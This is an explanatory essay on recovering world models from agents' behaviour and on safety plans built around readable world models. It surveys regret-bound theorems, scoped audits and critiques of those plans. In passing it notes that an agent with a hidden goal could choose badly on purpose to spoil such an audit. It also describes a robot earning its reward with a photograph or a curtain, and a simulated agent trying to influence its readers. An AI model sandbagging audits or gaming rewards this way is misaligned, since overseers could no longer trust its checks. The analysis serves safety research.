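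Many agents use networks that turn observations directly into actions, without an explicit world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent must still encode a world model if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

They assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, and that every state can be reached from every other. The robot in the room would need an extra action for putting down the key, since otherwise it could never return to a state where it isn't holding the key. The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence, such as "fetch the key, then open the door", and its depth is the number of steps. A goal can also offer a choice between two sequences.

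The agent has to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \geq (1 - \delta) \max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi),$$

where the maximum is over all policies $\pi$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy. The theorem says that the agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p = T(s' \mid s, a)$, with

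$$|\hat p - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a door opens on 90% of attempts, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ yields an estimate of that probability that is off by at most 0.045. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best policy, provided it does so for goals of depth 9,001.

The estimate comes from offering the agent choices that amount to bets. Suppose the robot has to try the closed door ten times, returning to the same starting state after each attempt. It can achieve its goal either by the door opening at most $r$ times or by it opening more than $r$ times. If each option has to begin with a different action, the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen. The robot can't influence how often the door sticks, so its best choice is the more likely option.

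| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | more than 7 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | more than 8 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most 9 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 9. It would switch there only if the door opened on between about 84% and 93% of attempts, so its choices show that the probability is in that range. More attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error also depends on $\delta$.

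An agent's success at goals that concern only the next state doesn't show that it has learned how likely each outcome is. To choose the action most likely to open a door, a robot needs to know which action is best, but not whether it works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent for such goals needs no world model.

The extraction was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, which suggests that the method can tolerate some incompetence.

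The guarantee is weakest for rare accidents, which matter most in a safety audit. If toggling the door causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, the error bound for $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about the accident and still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the recovered model, not that the agent uses the model to choose its actions. The model is a table of probabilities, so somebody would still have to turn it into readable rules. The bets also assume that the agent pursues the goals people give it. An agent with a hidden goal could choose badly on purpose, which would make the recovered probabilities wrong.

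### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are good at some goals and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no imperfect agent can satisfy a regret bound for goals of every depth. An agent might succeed at a goal 1% less often than the best policy. If it must achieve that goal 69 times in a row, returning to the start each time, it succeeds less than half as often as the best policy. With more repetitions, the ratio of its success rate to the best policy's approaches zero. The proof covers agents that choose actions based only on the current state and the goal.

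According to the conference summary of *World Models in Pieces*, uniform reliability on all goals is impossible in complex environments. But the proof relies on long goals, not complexity, so it would also apply to the room if the robot could put down the key.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions, such as toggling the closed door with the key. The agent chooses between betting that the door will open exactly $r$ times and betting that it will open exactly $r + 1$ times. An algorithm uses these choices to calculate a range of probabilities, and certifies the transition if the true probability lies within that range. With ten attempts at the sticking door, a perfect agent switches at $r = 9$, which gives a range of 0.82 to 0.91 and an estimate of 0.86.

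The auditor needs to know the true probability beforehand, or at least have a good estimate of it. The test therefore doesn't teach the auditor anything about the door, but it does show whether the agent's choices fit the facts. For certified transitions, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $\delta$ is below 0.5. For 100 attempts, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. Part of this gap seems to come from counting differently, since each attempt adds two steps to the goal's depth. With the same count, the older bound would be about 3.7%.

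Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that had explored only part of it. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route when they put a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. They tested only one maze and an agent that plans with an explicit table of probabilities, so results for large neural networks could differ.

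If a transition isn't certified, either the agent's model or its planning could be at fault. Lu and colleagues prove that behavior alone can't show which, because for an agent that fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behavior counts as competent. For example, a robot that goes to the door without the key would be planning well in a world where the door needs no key.

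Lu and colleagues call their certificate a scoped audit, meaning that it covers only the transitions tested, not the agent's goals. The robot whose goal is to lock people in could still get a certificate for the door, because it needs accurate predictions about the door to succeed.

### Why some safety plans start with the world model

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, argue that being able to read and edit an advanced system's world model would be enough to make AI safe. They accept that the system's own goals might stay hidden. They would use concepts from its world model to specify the goal of a different system.

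Finding out what the variables in a world model represent addresses the pointers problem, which is how to make a reward depend on things in the world instead of the agent's observations of them. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a door closed and rewards it whenever its camera shows a closed door. The robot could earn the reward by holding a photograph of a closed door in front of the camera. If the designer can find the variable in the robot's world model that represents the door itself, the reward can depend on that variable instead of the image.

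These researchers also expect world models to be easier to read than goals. Many parts of a system have to use its knowledge of the world, so it should store that knowledge in one consistent format, while each habit or goal could have its own format. The evidence is mixed. When researchers edited an earlier language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower changed, but it didn't start mentioning the tower when asked about Rome.

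*Research Agenda*, a plan published in September 2025, goes further and proposes a standalone world model with no agent. The model is meant to contain enough knowledge to help people solve the problem of AI safety, for example by letting them learn how to interpret neural networks completely. It would be written in symbols that people can follow. Reading it would be like working through a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

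The plan assumes that the world is made of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. The author's evidence is that people understand complicated things this way, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. If the assumption holds, the shortest complete description of enough data would define each recurring pattern once and reuse it, as when one law describes thirty lamps. A system that searches for the shortest description in a language such as Python should therefore produce readable modules. The search could use neural networks as long as its output is symbolic.

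This is still a proposal without experiments. The author considers one of its three main subproblems well understood and another not yet formalized. There are only preliminary ideas for the third, which is how to sort raw data into examples of the same underlying structure.

### Goals that stay hidden

Critics of the first plan object that two agents can have the same concepts and very different purposes, like the two robots at the door. Its supporters agree, and say this is why they would build a new agent around a chosen concept. But they would still have to check that training gave the new agent the intended goal, because a readable variable for the door makes the goal easier to specify but doesn't show that the agent has adopted it.

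Leaving out the agent may not remove goals entirely. In a discussion of *Research Agenda*, one commenter points out that people and other agents shape much of the world, so an accurate model has to predict what they do. The model might therefore simulate agents in detail, and a simulated agent that suspected it was in a simulation could try to influence whoever reads the results. The author suggests training on data without agents, such as physics or biology, and representing agents by summaries instead of detailed simulations. The commenter doubts this would work, since agents affect nearly all the observations people can collect.

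Another commenter argues that a good world model has to come from something with interests, because there are endless facts to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and only an agent that cares about something has a reason to study one thing over another. The author replies that people can supply the interests by choosing the data and deciding which concepts to combine.

Even if the model has no goals, someone could connect it to a system that has them. The author accepts this risk and would share the dangerous parts only with trusted people. That safeguard is weak if the model is as powerful as planned, because a single leak would defeat it.

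### Concepts that people don't have

The shortest description of the world may use concepts that nobody has thought of. In the two-jointed arm, for example, momenta give shorter rules for the motors than velocities do. *Research Agenda* argues that the model would have to define any new concept in the starting language, and that the shortest definition would be a chain of simple steps. A reader who knows about velocities could learn what the momenta are from a short formula. A neural network would be a long definition because each of its weights adds to the length.

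This reply is plausible for momentum, but it depends on the world having a simple structure throughout. If some part of the world, such as the look of human faces, has no simple structure, the shortest description might still contain a large table of unexplained numbers. Short code can also be cryptic, though the author expects practical adjustments to fix this.

A familiar concept can also cause problems, because several variables may match it. "The door is closed" could correspond to the position of the door or to whether light comes through the doorway. These variables agree in ordinary data but differ if somebody hangs a curtain over an open doorway. A designer who picked the second variable would reward the robot for hanging the curtain.

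### Models too large to read

One commenter cites a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. The author replies that complex things can still be usable, just as people can find the Wikipedia article they need and follow its links without holding all of Wikipedia in mind.

The comparison works well for looking things up but less well for an audit, because someone who wants to know whether any sequence of actions leads to harm can't tell in advance which articles to read. A model checker could search the whole model automatically, at least if the model is small, but it would need a definition of harm in terms of the model's variables. People would first have to find the right variables, and a mistake there could let a dangerous plan pass the check.
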